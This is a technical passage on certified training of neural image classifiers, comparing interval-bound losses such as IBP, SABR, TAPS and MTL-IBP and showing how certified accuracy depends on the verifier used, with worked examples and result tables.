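Here the IBP calculation itself stays sound, and the guarantee is lost only when its result is mixed with the attack's lower value. At the same α, the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss because cross-entropy is convex in the margins, and the Exp-IBP loss never exceeds it because a weighted geometric mean is never greater than the arithmetic mean with the same weights.

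Mixing margins can give a very different loss from mixing losses. Suppose there is one rival class, the attack leaves a margin of 10, IBP's lower bound on the margin is −2, and α = 0.1. CC-IBP mixes the two margins into 8.8, which gives a loss of about 0.00015, so the loose bound has almost no effect on training. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses and gives 0.21, nearly all of it from the IBP term. This helps explain why the best coefficients differ so much. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255 they used 0.5 for all three.

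### The losses on two small networks

In the linear example from the first section, the margin is 3 + 2x₁, and both inputs range over [−1, 1]. The attack moves x₁ to −1 and finds the true worst margin of 1. For SABR with λ = 0.1, the small box has radius 0.1, so its center moves back to x₁ = −0.9, where the margin is 1.2. IBP's radius for the margin is four times the input radius, or 0.4, so the lower bound is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.37. MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 combines the adversarial loss of 0.31 and the IBP loss of 1.31 into 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 1.31, or 0.41.

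CC-IBP with α = 0.1 also gives a margin of 0.8, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. In a linear network, both the optimal radius and the IBP radius are proportional to the size of the box, so SABR and CC-IBP give the same margin whenever λ = α and the attack finds the worst corner. In a ReLU network they can differ, because the IBP radius loses this proportionality.

All these losses overestimate the truth here, because the attack succeeds. To see one fall short, take a network with one input x, a ReLU layer and the margin

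2.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5) − 7 · ReLU(−x − 0.5).

The image is at x = 0, and ε = 1. The margin peaks at x = −0.5 and falls on both sides, gently to 1 at x = 1 and steeply to −1 at x = −1. The network is therefore not robust, and its worst-case loss is 1.31, at x = −1. But an attack that starts above −0.5, as three quarters of the range does, increases the loss in small steps until it stops at x = 1, where the loss is only 0.31.

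SABR with λ = 0.1 then propagates the box from 0.8 to 1. The second ReLU is off throughout this box, so IBP is exact, and the SABR loss is also 0.31. A sound loss this low would prove the network robust. Enlarging the box leaves the SABR loss at 0.31 for every λ up to 0.75.

| Loss | Linear network | Network with two dips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.31 | 0.31 |
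| SABR, λ = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Exp-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| **Worst-case loss** | **0.31** | **1.31** |
| TAPS, split after the hidden layer | 1.31 | 2.58 |
| IBP | 1.31 | 2.58 |

TAPS equals IBP in both networks because only one linear layer follows the split, and IBP is exact for a single linear layer. TAPS needs more layers after the split to improve on IBP.

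The mixtures also underestimate the true value on the second network, but they would train it differently from SABR. The second ReLU, which causes the error at x = −1, is off across SABR's small box, so its weight of 7 gets no gradient from the SABR loss. The IBP part of a mixture covers the full box, so it pushes that weight down even though the attack missed the error. Random restarts would soon find the error in this example, and SABR would then correct it too. In an image with thousands of coordinates, a bad region can be much harder to find.

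### The case for precision

To explain why these losses train better networks than IBP does, Müller and colleagues proposed that a small, well-chosen box often gives a good proxy for the worst-case loss over the full box. On this view, training on a more precise estimate works better than adversarial training, which regularizes too weakly, or IBP, which regularizes too strongly.

Mao and colleagues measured the precision directly. They used a three-layer network small enough for mixed-integer programming to find the exact worst case for every MNIST test image. They defined the loss as the largest amount by which another class's score can exceed the correct class's score. They compared its exact value with estimates from IBP, PGD with 50 steps and 3 restarts, SABR with λ = 0.4, and TAPS. SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's.

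TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error and variance, which matters because large errors of opposite sign can cancel in the mean. The main comparison used a network trained with TAPS, which might have favored TAPS, but the ranking was the same on networks trained in other ways.

For larger networks, where the exact loss is impractical to compute, Mao and colleagues measured the share of images for which TAPS's hidden attack points were all classified correctly. Across their CIFAR-10 models, this share exceeded certified accuracy by an average of only 0.28 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.95 points. On MNIST, the average excess was 1.22 points.

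So TAPS really is precise. But IBP, SABR and TAPS differ in more than precision, since each also puts less pressure on the interval bounds than the one before. A comparison between them cannot tell which of the two changes improves the network. Mao and colleagues' own test of the weight on TAPS, on MNIST at ε = 0.3, suggests that the pressure matters a great deal:

| Weight of the TAPS gradient relative to IBP's | Standard | Adversarial | Certified |
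|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss alone | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% |
| 1 | 97.86% | 93.80% | 93.36% |
| 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% |
| 15 | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% |
| 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% |
| TAPS loss alone | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% |

A network trained with the TAPS loss alone, the most precise estimate in the study, withstood attacks on 94.5% of images, but the verifier could certify only 17.5%. The last three rows cover only part of the test set because certification reached a two-day limit, but a gap of 77 points is far too large for the incomplete sample to explain. Adding the much less precise IBP loss made the network certifiable.

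### Expressivity: an adjustable amount of regularization

De Palma and colleagues offer a different explanation, which does not require the loss to be an accurate estimate. They call a family of losses expressive if a single coefficient α moves it all the way from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. More exactly:

- at α = 0 the loss equals the adversarial loss, and at α = 1 it equals the IBP loss;
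- in between, it never leaves the range between those two values;
- it changes continuously with α and increases as α increases.

CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP provably meet this definition. SABR does too, with λ in the role of α. Its small box for one λ lies inside the box for any larger λ, so the lower bounds cannot rise as λ grows.

They hypothesize that this range of adjustment produces the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. The right α makes the network just easy enough for the verifier to check after training, while keeping as much standard accuracy as possible. A less precise verifier or a harder verification problem requires a larger α.

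If the hypothesis is right, the exact formula should matter little once α is well tuned. The TinyImageNet results at 1/255 support this. Müller and colleagues reported 28.85% standard and 20.46% certified accuracy for SABR with λ = 0.4. De Palma and colleagues retrained it with λ = 0.01 and reached 38.68% and 25.85%. CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP all came within about one percentage point of the retrained SABR, so tuning SABR gained far more than replacing it. However, the retrained SABR also had an L1 penalty 50 times as large, so λ may not account for the whole gain. De Palma and colleagues also tuned all these methods on the evaluation images.

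The lower end of the range also matters. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attack point in CC-IBP with the unperturbed image and raised α to compensate, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 62.94% to 38.80% at 2/255, but only from 35.27% to 33.21% at 8/255. A mixture of the ordinary loss and the IBP loss, like the one Gowal and colleagues used in 2018, therefore seems a poor substitute for CC-IBP at small radii, though a full comparison would test the mixture with many values of α.

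A crude attack is often enough. At 8/255, MTL-IBP reached 35.44% certified accuracy with a single-step attack and 35.19% with an eight-step attack. At 2/255, the eight-step attack did better, with 63.24% against 62.67%. A stronger attack brings the lower value closer to the true one, so if precision mattered most, we would expect the stronger attack to help at both radii.

### Testing precision against trade-offs

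De Palma and colleagues then tested whether the α that gives the most precise loss also gives the best network. They trained CNN7 on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, using five values of α for each, from 0.001 to 0.03 at 2/255 and from 0.3 to 0.7 at 8/255.

They approximated the exact worst-case loss on 100 held-out images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin and using the resulting upper bound. They then selected α in two ways. The first minimized the sum of the ordinary loss and the branch-and-bound loss, and the second minimized the average gap between the training loss and the branch-and-bound loss. After selecting α, they retrained on all the training images and evaluated on the test set. Each cell below gives α, then standard and certified accuracy.

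| Method and radius | α with the lowest summed loss | α with the most precise loss |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, 2/255 | 0.01: 79.95%, 63.70% | 0.003: 81.93%, 61.12% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 0.007: 79.26%, 63.33% | 0.003: 79.86%, 62.43% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 0.01: 79.69%, 63.33% | 0.003: 81.48%, 60.01% |
| CC-IBP, 8/255 | 0.5: 53.62%, 35.11% | 0.7: 51.45%, 35.29% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 0.3: 57.15%, 33.84% | 0.3: 57.15%, 33.84% |
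| SABR, 8/255 | 0.4: 57.23%, 33.47% | 0.7: 51.95%, 35.01% |

In five of the six cases, the most precise loss did not have the best trade-off, measured as the sum of the two accuracies. At 2/255, the sums differ by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, and the table reports one network per setting. At 8/255, the differences reach 3.7 points for SABR.

The direction of the errors is more informative than their size. At 2/255, the best networks came from losses that overestimated the branch-and-bound loss, and at 8/255 from losses that underestimated it. The finding at 2/255 is more certain, because the branch-and-bound loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so any loss that exceeds it also exceeds the true one. At 8/255, a loss below the branch-and-bound loss might still be close to the true worst-case loss.

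At 2/255, selecting α by precision produced networks with higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy. At 8/255, it did the opposite for CC-IBP and SABR, so someone who cared only about certified accuracy at that radius would prefer the more precise losses. Selecting by precision therefore picks one point on the trade-off between the two accuracies, and there is no general reason to expect that point to be the one a user wants.

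The settings that work best at 2/255 also fit poorly with the idea of estimating the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues ran the attack for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP over a radius of 4.2/255, more than twice the target, and trained SABR over the same radius. SABR's small box could then lie well outside the region that the verifier later checks. SABR trained this way still did slightly better than the original SABR, which had reached 79.24% standard and 62.84% certified accuracy.

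### Why an exact loss would not be enough

The linear example shows why precision alone cannot be the goal. Rewriting both of its hidden units as x₁ makes IBP exact without changing the margin. All the losses with an interval component then equal the true 0.31. The amount by which each loss falls is its incentive to make the switch:

- IBP falls by 1.00.
- MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 falls by 0.10.
- SABR with λ = 0.1 and CC-IBP with α = 0.1 fall by 0.06.
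- The worst-case loss does not fall at all.

The worst-case loss depends only on the function the network computes, but the difficulty of verifying the network also depends on how its weights compute that function. Training on the exact worst-case loss would therefore penalize a lack of robustness but would not directly penalize being hard to verify. IBP's overestimate of that loss adds the second penalty, and α or λ sets its size.

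The evidence favors adjustable regularization as the main reason these losses work, though precision still has some explanatory value. The adversarial and IBP losses are both poor estimates on most networks, and the best results come from losses between them, as the precision account predicts. Any account with an adjustable penalty predicts the same pattern, and also explains the results in the table above and why the TAPS loss fails on its own.

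A loss may not have to be expressive in De Palma and colleagues' sense to work well at small radii. IBP-R is not expressive, because no setting of its penalty turns it into the IBP loss, but it comes close to the expressive losses at these radii. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) retrained IBP-R under the same conditions as the methods it was compared with. On TinyImageNet, IBP-R averaged 41.10% standard and 25.95% certified accuracy, against 41.20% and 26.37% for MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its certified accuracy was 2.4 points below that of MTL-IBP. At 8/255, the gap in earlier work was larger, with certified accuracy of about 28% for IBP-R and about 35% for MTL-IBP.

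This pattern makes sense if a method needs to cover only the part of the range that suits the task. At 2/255, good values of α are close to zero, so a method built on adversarial training loses little by lacking the IBP end. At 8/255, the best values are around one half, and a method that cannot move that far toward IBP falls behind. The hypothesis implies that a good α exists but gives no way to find it except by training and verifying many networks.

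### Learning from a robust teacher

In the same 2026 paper, De Palma also adds a loss term that does not involve the correct class, which moves the training loss further from an estimate of the worst-case loss. The method is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a certifiable student network learns to imitate a teacher with the same architecture. The teacher is an adversarially trained network, which is more accurate but hard to verify.

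The student imitates the teacher's features, meaning the values just before the last linear layer. Ideally, its features would stay close to the teacher's features for the unperturbed image wherever the attacker moved the input. The largest squared distance over the box is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, so De Palma replaces it with a mixture of attack and bound, as in CC-IBP. For feature i, write hᵢ for the student's value at the attack point, [lᵢ, uᵢ] for its IBP interval over the full box, and tᵢ for the teacher's value. The mixed interval and the penalty R are

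Lᵢ = (1 − α)hᵢ + αlᵢ and Uᵢ = (1 − α)hᵢ + αuᵢ

R = Σ max[(Lᵢ − tᵢ)², (Uᵢ − tᵢ)²]

For example, suppose the teacher's value is 2, the student's value at the attack point is 1.5, and the IBP interval is [0, 4]. With α = 0.1, the mixed interval is [1.35, 1.75], and its farther end is 0.65 from the teacher's value, which gives a penalty of 0.42. With α = 0 the penalty would be 0.25, and with α = 1 it would be 4. A wide interval increases the penalty, so this term also encourages tight bounds.

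The full training loss, called CC-Dist, is

CC-Dist = CC-IBP loss + βR, with β = 5 divided by the number of features.

Both parts use the same α. De Palma proves that passing the mixed feature intervals through the last linear layer gives exactly the mixed margins that CC-IBP uses, so changing α adjusts both parts together.

Standard accuracy, averaged over six training runs, improves in every setting. ImageNet64 is a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with 1,000 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

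| Setting | CC-IBP, standard | CC-Dist, standard | CC-IBP, certified | CC-Dist, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

The gains in certified accuracy are clear except at 8/255, where the 0.16-point difference is well within the variation between runs. Teachers also improved MTL-IBP, SABR and IBP-R at the small radii, although only MTL-IBP's gains in certified accuracy were statistically clear. At 8/255, they did not significantly improve either MTL-IBP or SABR.

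The student's certifiability does not come from the teacher. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, the verifier certified the teacher on 1.2% and the student on 64.4%. The teacher's standard accuracy was 88.23% and the student's was 81.55%, so the student gained only part of the teacher's advantage. At 8/255 the gap in standard accuracy was much wider (78.16% against 55.13%), and De Palma suggests that teachers help less there because the two networks are less alike. The teacher's robustness does matter, since ordinarily trained teachers gave worse results.

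The coefficient β is a second control on the trade-off. At 2/255, standard accuracy and resistance to attacks increased steadily as β rose, while certified accuracy peaked and then fell, much as it does when α moves away from its best value. Simpler versions of the penalty, which compare features only at the attack point or only at the unperturbed image, were competitive with the full version at this radius. As with the classification loss, a closer approximation of the worst case did not explain the improvement.

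## How certified accuracy depends on the verifier

De Palma's verifier could certify the student network on most images but its teacher on almost none, so even a strong verifier cannot make up for every kind of training. The case for unsound losses requires only that a strong verifier can certify accurate networks with fairly loose interval bounds, so training does not have to make those bounds tight. Müller and colleagues tested this by varying how strongly training pushed networks toward tight interval bounds and then checking each network with three verifiers.

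### One network, three verifiers

They trained SABR networks on CIFAR-10 with subselection ratios λ from 0.0125, where the propagated box is tiny, to 1, which is ordinary IBP training. They checked each network on the first 1,000 test images with IBP, DeepPoly and MN-BaB, and also attacked it using PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. Verification does not change the weights, so any difference between two verifiers' results on the same network comes only from the verifiers.

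At λ = 1, the three verifiers certified nearly the same share of images. As λ fell, standard and adversarial accuracy rose and the certified shares diverged. IBP's share dropped quickly, even though SABR training uses IBP. DeepPoly's share dropped more slowly, but it never increased as the networks became more accurate. MN-BaB's share rose at first, because there were more robust images to certify, and then fell once λ became too small even for branch and bound.

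The pattern was similar across perturbation radii. It was stronger on a version of CNN7 with half as many filters, and Müller and colleagues attribute this to narrow networks being easier to over-regularize.

The best λ therefore depends on the verifier. Someone who can only run IBP should train with λ close to 1, while someone with MN-BaB can lower it and gain both standard and certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues conclude that provably robust networks do not necessarily need as much regularization as IBP training imposes. Their results support this over the range where lowering λ raises the share of inputs MN-BaB certifies. At still smaller values of λ, the networks withstand more attacks, but MN-BaB certifies fewer inputs.

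### What branch and bound recovers

The ReLU example from the first section shows why lowering λ calls for a better verifier. Its margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the unperturbed input is (0, 0). For a general radius ε, the three methods give these lower limits on the margin:

| Verifier | Lower limit on the margin | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2.5 − 4ε | 0.625 |
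| Linear relaxation | 2.5 − 3ε | 0.833 |
| Branch and bound (exact) | 2.5 − 2ε | 1.25 |

IBP gives the loosest bound because it allows both ReLUs to reach 2ε at once, even though one requires x₂ = ε and the other requires x₂ = −ε. Linear relaxation avoids this error but replaces the ReLUs with linear bounds, which are looser than the ReLUs themselves. Splitting the neurons removes that looseness.

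Now suppose training uses SABR with ε = 1. The attack moves x₁ to 1, and the center of the small box moves back to x₁ = 1 − λ. Over this box, IBP's upper bounds on the two ReLUs add up to 2 + 2λ, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 2λ. The true minimum over the full box is 0.5, so the bound is loose by 2λ.

Removing all this slack without changing the function would lower the SABR loss (λ = 0.1) by only 0.08, from 0.55 to 0.47, but would lower the IBP loss (λ = 1) by 1.23. SABR training can therefore leave this network mostly unchanged, while IBP training puts strong pressure on it to change. The unchanged network is robust at ε = 1, but branch and bound is the only one of the three verifiers that can prove it.

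Some unstable ReLUs cause little error. If a ReLU's input z ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u, the upper line in the relaxation has a height of −lu/(u − l) at z = 0. An interval of [−2, 2] gives a height of 1. An interval of [−0.1, 3.9] is just as wide but gives a height of only about 0.1, because the neuron is active on almost all of it.

De Palma and colleagues use this height to choose which neuron to split. For each neuron, they multiply the height by the weight of its upper line in the current bound, and they rank neurons by this score. Computing the scores takes only one backward pass through the network. Splitting a neuron removes this product from the bound, so a high score suggests a large improvement. When a few neurons account for most of the error, a few splits may be enough for a proof.

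### The training loss under tighter bounds

Certified accuracy measures only whether each proof succeeds. To see how loose the bounds are, Müller and colleagues took one network trained with IBP and one trained with SABR at λ = 0.05. On each network, they propagated boxes of various sizes around the test images and compared the loss computed from IBP bounds with the loss computed from DeepPoly bounds.

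Over the full box, the IBP loss was much higher for the SABR network than for the IBP network. Using DeepPoly instead reduced the loss substantially for the SABR network but not at all for the IBP network. Both methods give sound bounds, so no attacker could raise the loss above the lower DeepPoly value. The choice of verifier hardly matters for the IBP network because DeepPoly doesn't tighten its bound.

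Müller and colleagues see this as further evidence that the IBP network is over-regularized. The comparison shows only that the network's bounds are tight. They are tighter than necessary if looser networks can be more accurate and still be certified, and the experiment with three verifiers gives more direct evidence on whether they can.

Centering the boxes on adversarial examples instead of the original images raised the loss, mainly for small boxes, but changing the training method or the bounding method had a far larger effect.

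### Old networks, new verifier

Part of the apparent progress in certified training could come from better verifiers, since earlier papers often certified their networks with IBP alone. Müller and colleagues checked this by running MN-BaB on other researchers' published networks.

For the IBP network of Shi and colleagues at 8/255, certified accuracy rose only from 34.97% to 35.30%. For a network trained with CROWN-IBP at 2/255, it rose from 53.97% to 58.19%. The published weights did not quite reproduce the accuracy in the original paper, so these two figures may describe slightly different networks. COLT networks gained little, but they had already been verified with mixed-integer programming, which is similarly precise.

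De Palma and colleagues observe that networks trained on upper bounds typically don't benefit from a verifier more precise than the bounds used in training, whereas methods that combine attacks with bounds produce networks suited to precise verifiers. CROWN-IBP's gain of four points is a substantial exception, so comparisons that use old published figures can exaggerate the advantage of newer losses.

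Still, better verification could not have raised the CROWN-IBP network's certified accuracy to SABR's 62.57%. In the same comparison, attacks reduced the CROWN-IBP network's accuracy to 59.58%, and no sound verifier can certify a larger share of images than that.

### How many images remain undecided

A better verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most the difference between adversarial and certified accuracy. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues attacked the certifiably trained networks with PGD and with MN-BaB's search for counterexamples. MN-BaB is complete, so the difference is the share of images it left undecided when time ran out. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, that is 11 of the 10,000 test images for IBP, 195 for SABR and 328 for MTL-IBP.

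The table gives certified and adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, followed by the gap between them in percentage points for three settings.

| Training | Certified, 2/255 | Adversarial, 2/255 | Gap, 2/255 | Gap, 8/255 | Gap, TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11% | 57.28% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| TAPS | 61.27% | 62.62% | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
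| STAPS | 64.21% | 66.09% | 1.88 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| SABR | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| PGD | about 0% | 72.41% | about 72 | about 36 | about 33 |

IBP has lower certified accuracy than MTL-IBP at 2/255 because the IBP network withstands fewer attacks. Even a perfect verifier could not raise IBP's certified accuracy above 56.10%, which is more than eight points below what MN-BaB already certifies for MTL-IBP.

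Training with unsound losses leaves more images undecided than IBP training does in every column, but the gaps are small compared with the gains in certified accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255 the gaps shrink to less than one point. This is consistent with the larger λ and α that these methods use there, which make their networks more like IBP networks.

For PGD training, the undecided share is close to 100%. The estimate of about zero certified accuracy rests on only ten failed proofs per setting, which are not strong evidence on their own. Even if the verifier could certify a quarter of all images, it would fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time. But De Palma's adversarially trained teacher was certified on only 1.2% of 500 images, which supports the same conclusion.

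### What depends on the verifier

It is tempting to say that certified accuracy depends mostly on the verifier. Whether this is true depends on what stays fixed.

A fixed network is robust on a fixed share of images, and the verifier determines how many of those images are certified. The choice of verifier matters greatly for a SABR network with a small λ, where IBP certifies few images and MN-BaB certifies many. It hardly matters for a network trained with IBP. It could in principle matter a great deal for a network trained with PGD, but all current verifiers certify almost no images there.

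Certified accuracy varies at least as much when the verifier stays fixed and the training changes. With MN-BaB, it ranges from about zero to 64% in the table. The number of certificates depends on both the verifier and the training, although whether each certificate is valid depends only on the verifier.

Even with λ and the verifier fixed, details of the training loss can matter a great deal. Müller and colleagues trained several versions of SABR at 2/255 with λ = 0.05 and changed only how they placed the small box:

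| Center of the small box | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Near a PGD attack point | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Near a single-step attack point | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Random | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| Unperturbed image | 82.5% | 27.4% |

Moving the box away from the attack point reduces the number of certificates by more than half. The comparison does not include adversarial accuracy, so it is unclear whether the networks are less robust, harder to verify, or both.

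Certified accuracy can also rise after training, because verifiers improve. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe an addition to α,β-CROWN that discards parts of the search region already proved safe and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. This more than halved the total running time on a control problem. Such advances could raise the certified accuracy of an MTL-IBP network by up to 3.3 points at 2/255, but would barely raise that of an IBP network.

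### The part played by unstable ReLUs

The number of unstable ReLUs helps explain why branch and bound succeeds on SABR networks and fails on PGD networks. At 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that 1.2% of ReLUs were unstable with IBP training, 3.7% with SABR and 65.5% with PGD. CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs for a CIFAR-10 image, so if those shares held in every layer, roughly 2,700 ReLUs would be unstable in the IBP network, 8,500 in the SABR network and 150,000 in the PGD network.

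Even for the IBP network, no verifier could try every combination of neurons being on or off, since 2,700 neurons allow 2²⁷⁰⁰ combinations. Branch and bound works when the relaxed bound is close enough to the true minimum that a modest number of splits can remove the remaining error.

The figure for PGD probably overstates how many neurons switch, because Müller and colleagues counted a ReLU as unstable if its IBP interval contained zero, and wide intervals contain zero more often. Mao and colleagues sampled 50 random changes to each image and recorded which neurons switched, a method that can only undercount. For certifiably trained networks, the two counts nearly agreed.

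When unstable neurons were counted by sampling on MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many as EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the count based on interval bounds was 55 times smaller for IBP than for PGD. The datasets and training methods differ, but a gap this large suggests that many of the PGD network's "unstable" neurons never switch and that the intervals are too wide to show it. A more precise verifier can identify some of these neurons as stable, but MN-BaB, which uses tighter bounds than IBP, still could not certify the PGD networks.

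These counts come from networks that differ in many other ways. ReluSplitter, a tool that Ladner and colleagues describe in their report on the 2026 verification competition, isolates the effect better by making stable neurons unstable without changing the function that the network computes. One way to do this starts from a neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 3. Its output is z, which also equals

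2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

The new expression has two unstable ReLUs in place of a stable one. Linear relaxation was exact for the original neuron, but its upper bound on the new expression can be up to 0.5 too high.

ReluSplitter, a tool designed to make properties harder to verify, shows that the difficulty lies partly in a network's weights and not only in the function it computes. But the two best verifiers in the competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 120 instances of the ReluSplitter benchmark, which mixes original and altered networks, so additional unstable neurons do not necessarily prevent a proof.

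### Current verifiers on certifiably trained networks

The 2026 competition also included a benchmark of networks produced by certified training. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six networks trained with MTL-IBP: a standard and a wider CNN7 for each of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and TinyImageNet at 1/255. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had tried to verify each network on 10,000 images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided, or about 5%.

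The undecided cases were unevenly distributed. At 8/255, they made up only 1.3% of the images for either network. At 2/255, they made up 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for the wider one. These shares are large enough to leave open which of the two is more robust:

| CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified plus undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
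| Wider CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |

The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wider network could be ahead with a perfect verifier. In this case, the verifier and its time limit may determine which network looks better.

For the benchmark, Kaulen chose ten images per network based on how long α,β-CROWN took to decide them. Two took up to 10 seconds, two took 10 to 100 seconds, three took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three remained undecided. The 60 instances are therefore much harder than a random sample. The competition's time limits totaled six hours, an average of six minutes per instance.

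| Verifier | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Solved, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Two other tools found a few counterexamples but proved nothing. Vibecheck was a newcomer that its two developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then tries linear relaxation, without branch and bound. It found as many counterexamples as the best verifiers but proved no instances. Running without a GPU may have limited it, but the result agrees with the SABR experiment, where DeepPoly could not take advantage of the more accurate networks. For these MTL-IBP networks, simple attacks find most of the failures, and the proofs come from branch and bound.

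Together, the tools solved 39 of the 60 instances and left 21 open, since Vibecheck found one counterexample that α,β-CROWN missed. Only 18 of the 60 had been undecided when Kaulen selected them, so α,β-CROWN had already solved at least three of the open instances when it had up to 1,000 seconds.

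## Where weaker regularization helps, and where it does not

At small perturbation radii, regularizing the interval bounds less can raise both standard and certified accuracy, provided a strong verifier checks the network. At larger radii (8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST), the newer losses certify hardly any more images than IBP training. Tightness measurements and comparisons between carefully tuned methods show how the benefit shrinks as the radius grows.

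### Lowering the subselection ratio

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and tracked tightness while lowering SABR's subselection ratio λ, where λ = 1 gives IBP training. As λ decreased, tightness fell sharply and both standard and certified accuracy improved, until tightness dropped below 0.5 at λ = 0.4. IBP's extra tightness was over-regularization because it lowered standard accuracy without producing any additional certificates.

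STAPS, which combines SABR's small box with TAPS's attack on the later layers, showed a similar but weaker trend. As Mao and colleagues left more ReLU layers to the attack, the bounds became looser and both kinds of accuracy rose. The range was narrower because STAPS with no layers left to the attack is SABR rather than IBP.

The joint improvement can continue below λ = 0.4. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues obtained their best SABR network at 2/255 with λ = 0.1, and the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy in Kaulen and colleagues' search used λ = 0.029. Both networks were also trained at a larger radius than 2/255 and were verified with up to 1,000 seconds per image, compared with 200 in the original sweep. The best λ depends on such choices, but in CTBench certified accuracy still rises and later falls for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP, as Müller and colleagues found for SABR.

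### Tightness follows the propagated box

SABR's small box has radius λε, so a small λ can offset a large ε. Mao and colleagues trained CNN3 on CIFAR-10 at many values of ε with three values of λ, and found that tightness depended mainly on the product λε, not on ε itself. The same was true on MNIST, except at radii above 0.2.

The ReLU example from the first section suggests a reason. SABR's lower limit on the margin is too low by 2λε. This slack is 0.2 both when λ = 0.1 and ε = 1 and when λ = 0.4 and ε = 0.25, so tightening the bounds would raise the lower limit by the same amount in both cases.

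A network can therefore train against attacks over a large box without having to become tight. If this were enough for certification, a small λ would work well at every radius. But the settings that performed best in CTBench shift strongly toward IBP as the radius grows:

| Setting | SABR's λ | Radius of SABR's small box | MTL-IBP's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
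| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.3/255 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 5.6/255 | 0.5 |

The box radii account for SABR's larger training radii, which were 0.2 for the MNIST target of 0.1 and 3/255 for the CIFAR-10 target of 2/255. On CIFAR-10, the target radius grows by a factor of 4, but the radius of the best small box grows by about 19.

The search ranges in CTBench partly predetermined this shift, because Mao and colleagues tried only values of α from 0.01 to 0.05 at the small radii and from 0.4 to 0.6 at the large ones. Kaulen and colleagues let both α and λ range from 0.001 to 0.5 at every radius and found the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the α that gave the highest certified accuracy rose from 0.002 at 2/255 to 0.488 at 8/255, and the corresponding λ rose from 0.029 to 0.5. Since 0.5 was the upper end of their range, larger values might have worked better at 8/255.

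### Five methods on one network

Mao and colleagues also compared the tightness of five training methods on the four-layer convolutional network that COLT and IBP-R use for CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the value at 2/255, then at 8/255.

| Method | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001, 0.007 | 81.2%, 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 0.009, 0.057 | 78.4%, 51.7% | 60.7%, 26.7% |
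| IBP-R | 0.033, 0.124 | 78.2%, 51.4% | 62.0%, 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182, 0.950 | 75.6%, 48.2% | 57.7%, 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803, 0.977 | 63.0%, 42.2% | 51.3%, 31.0% |

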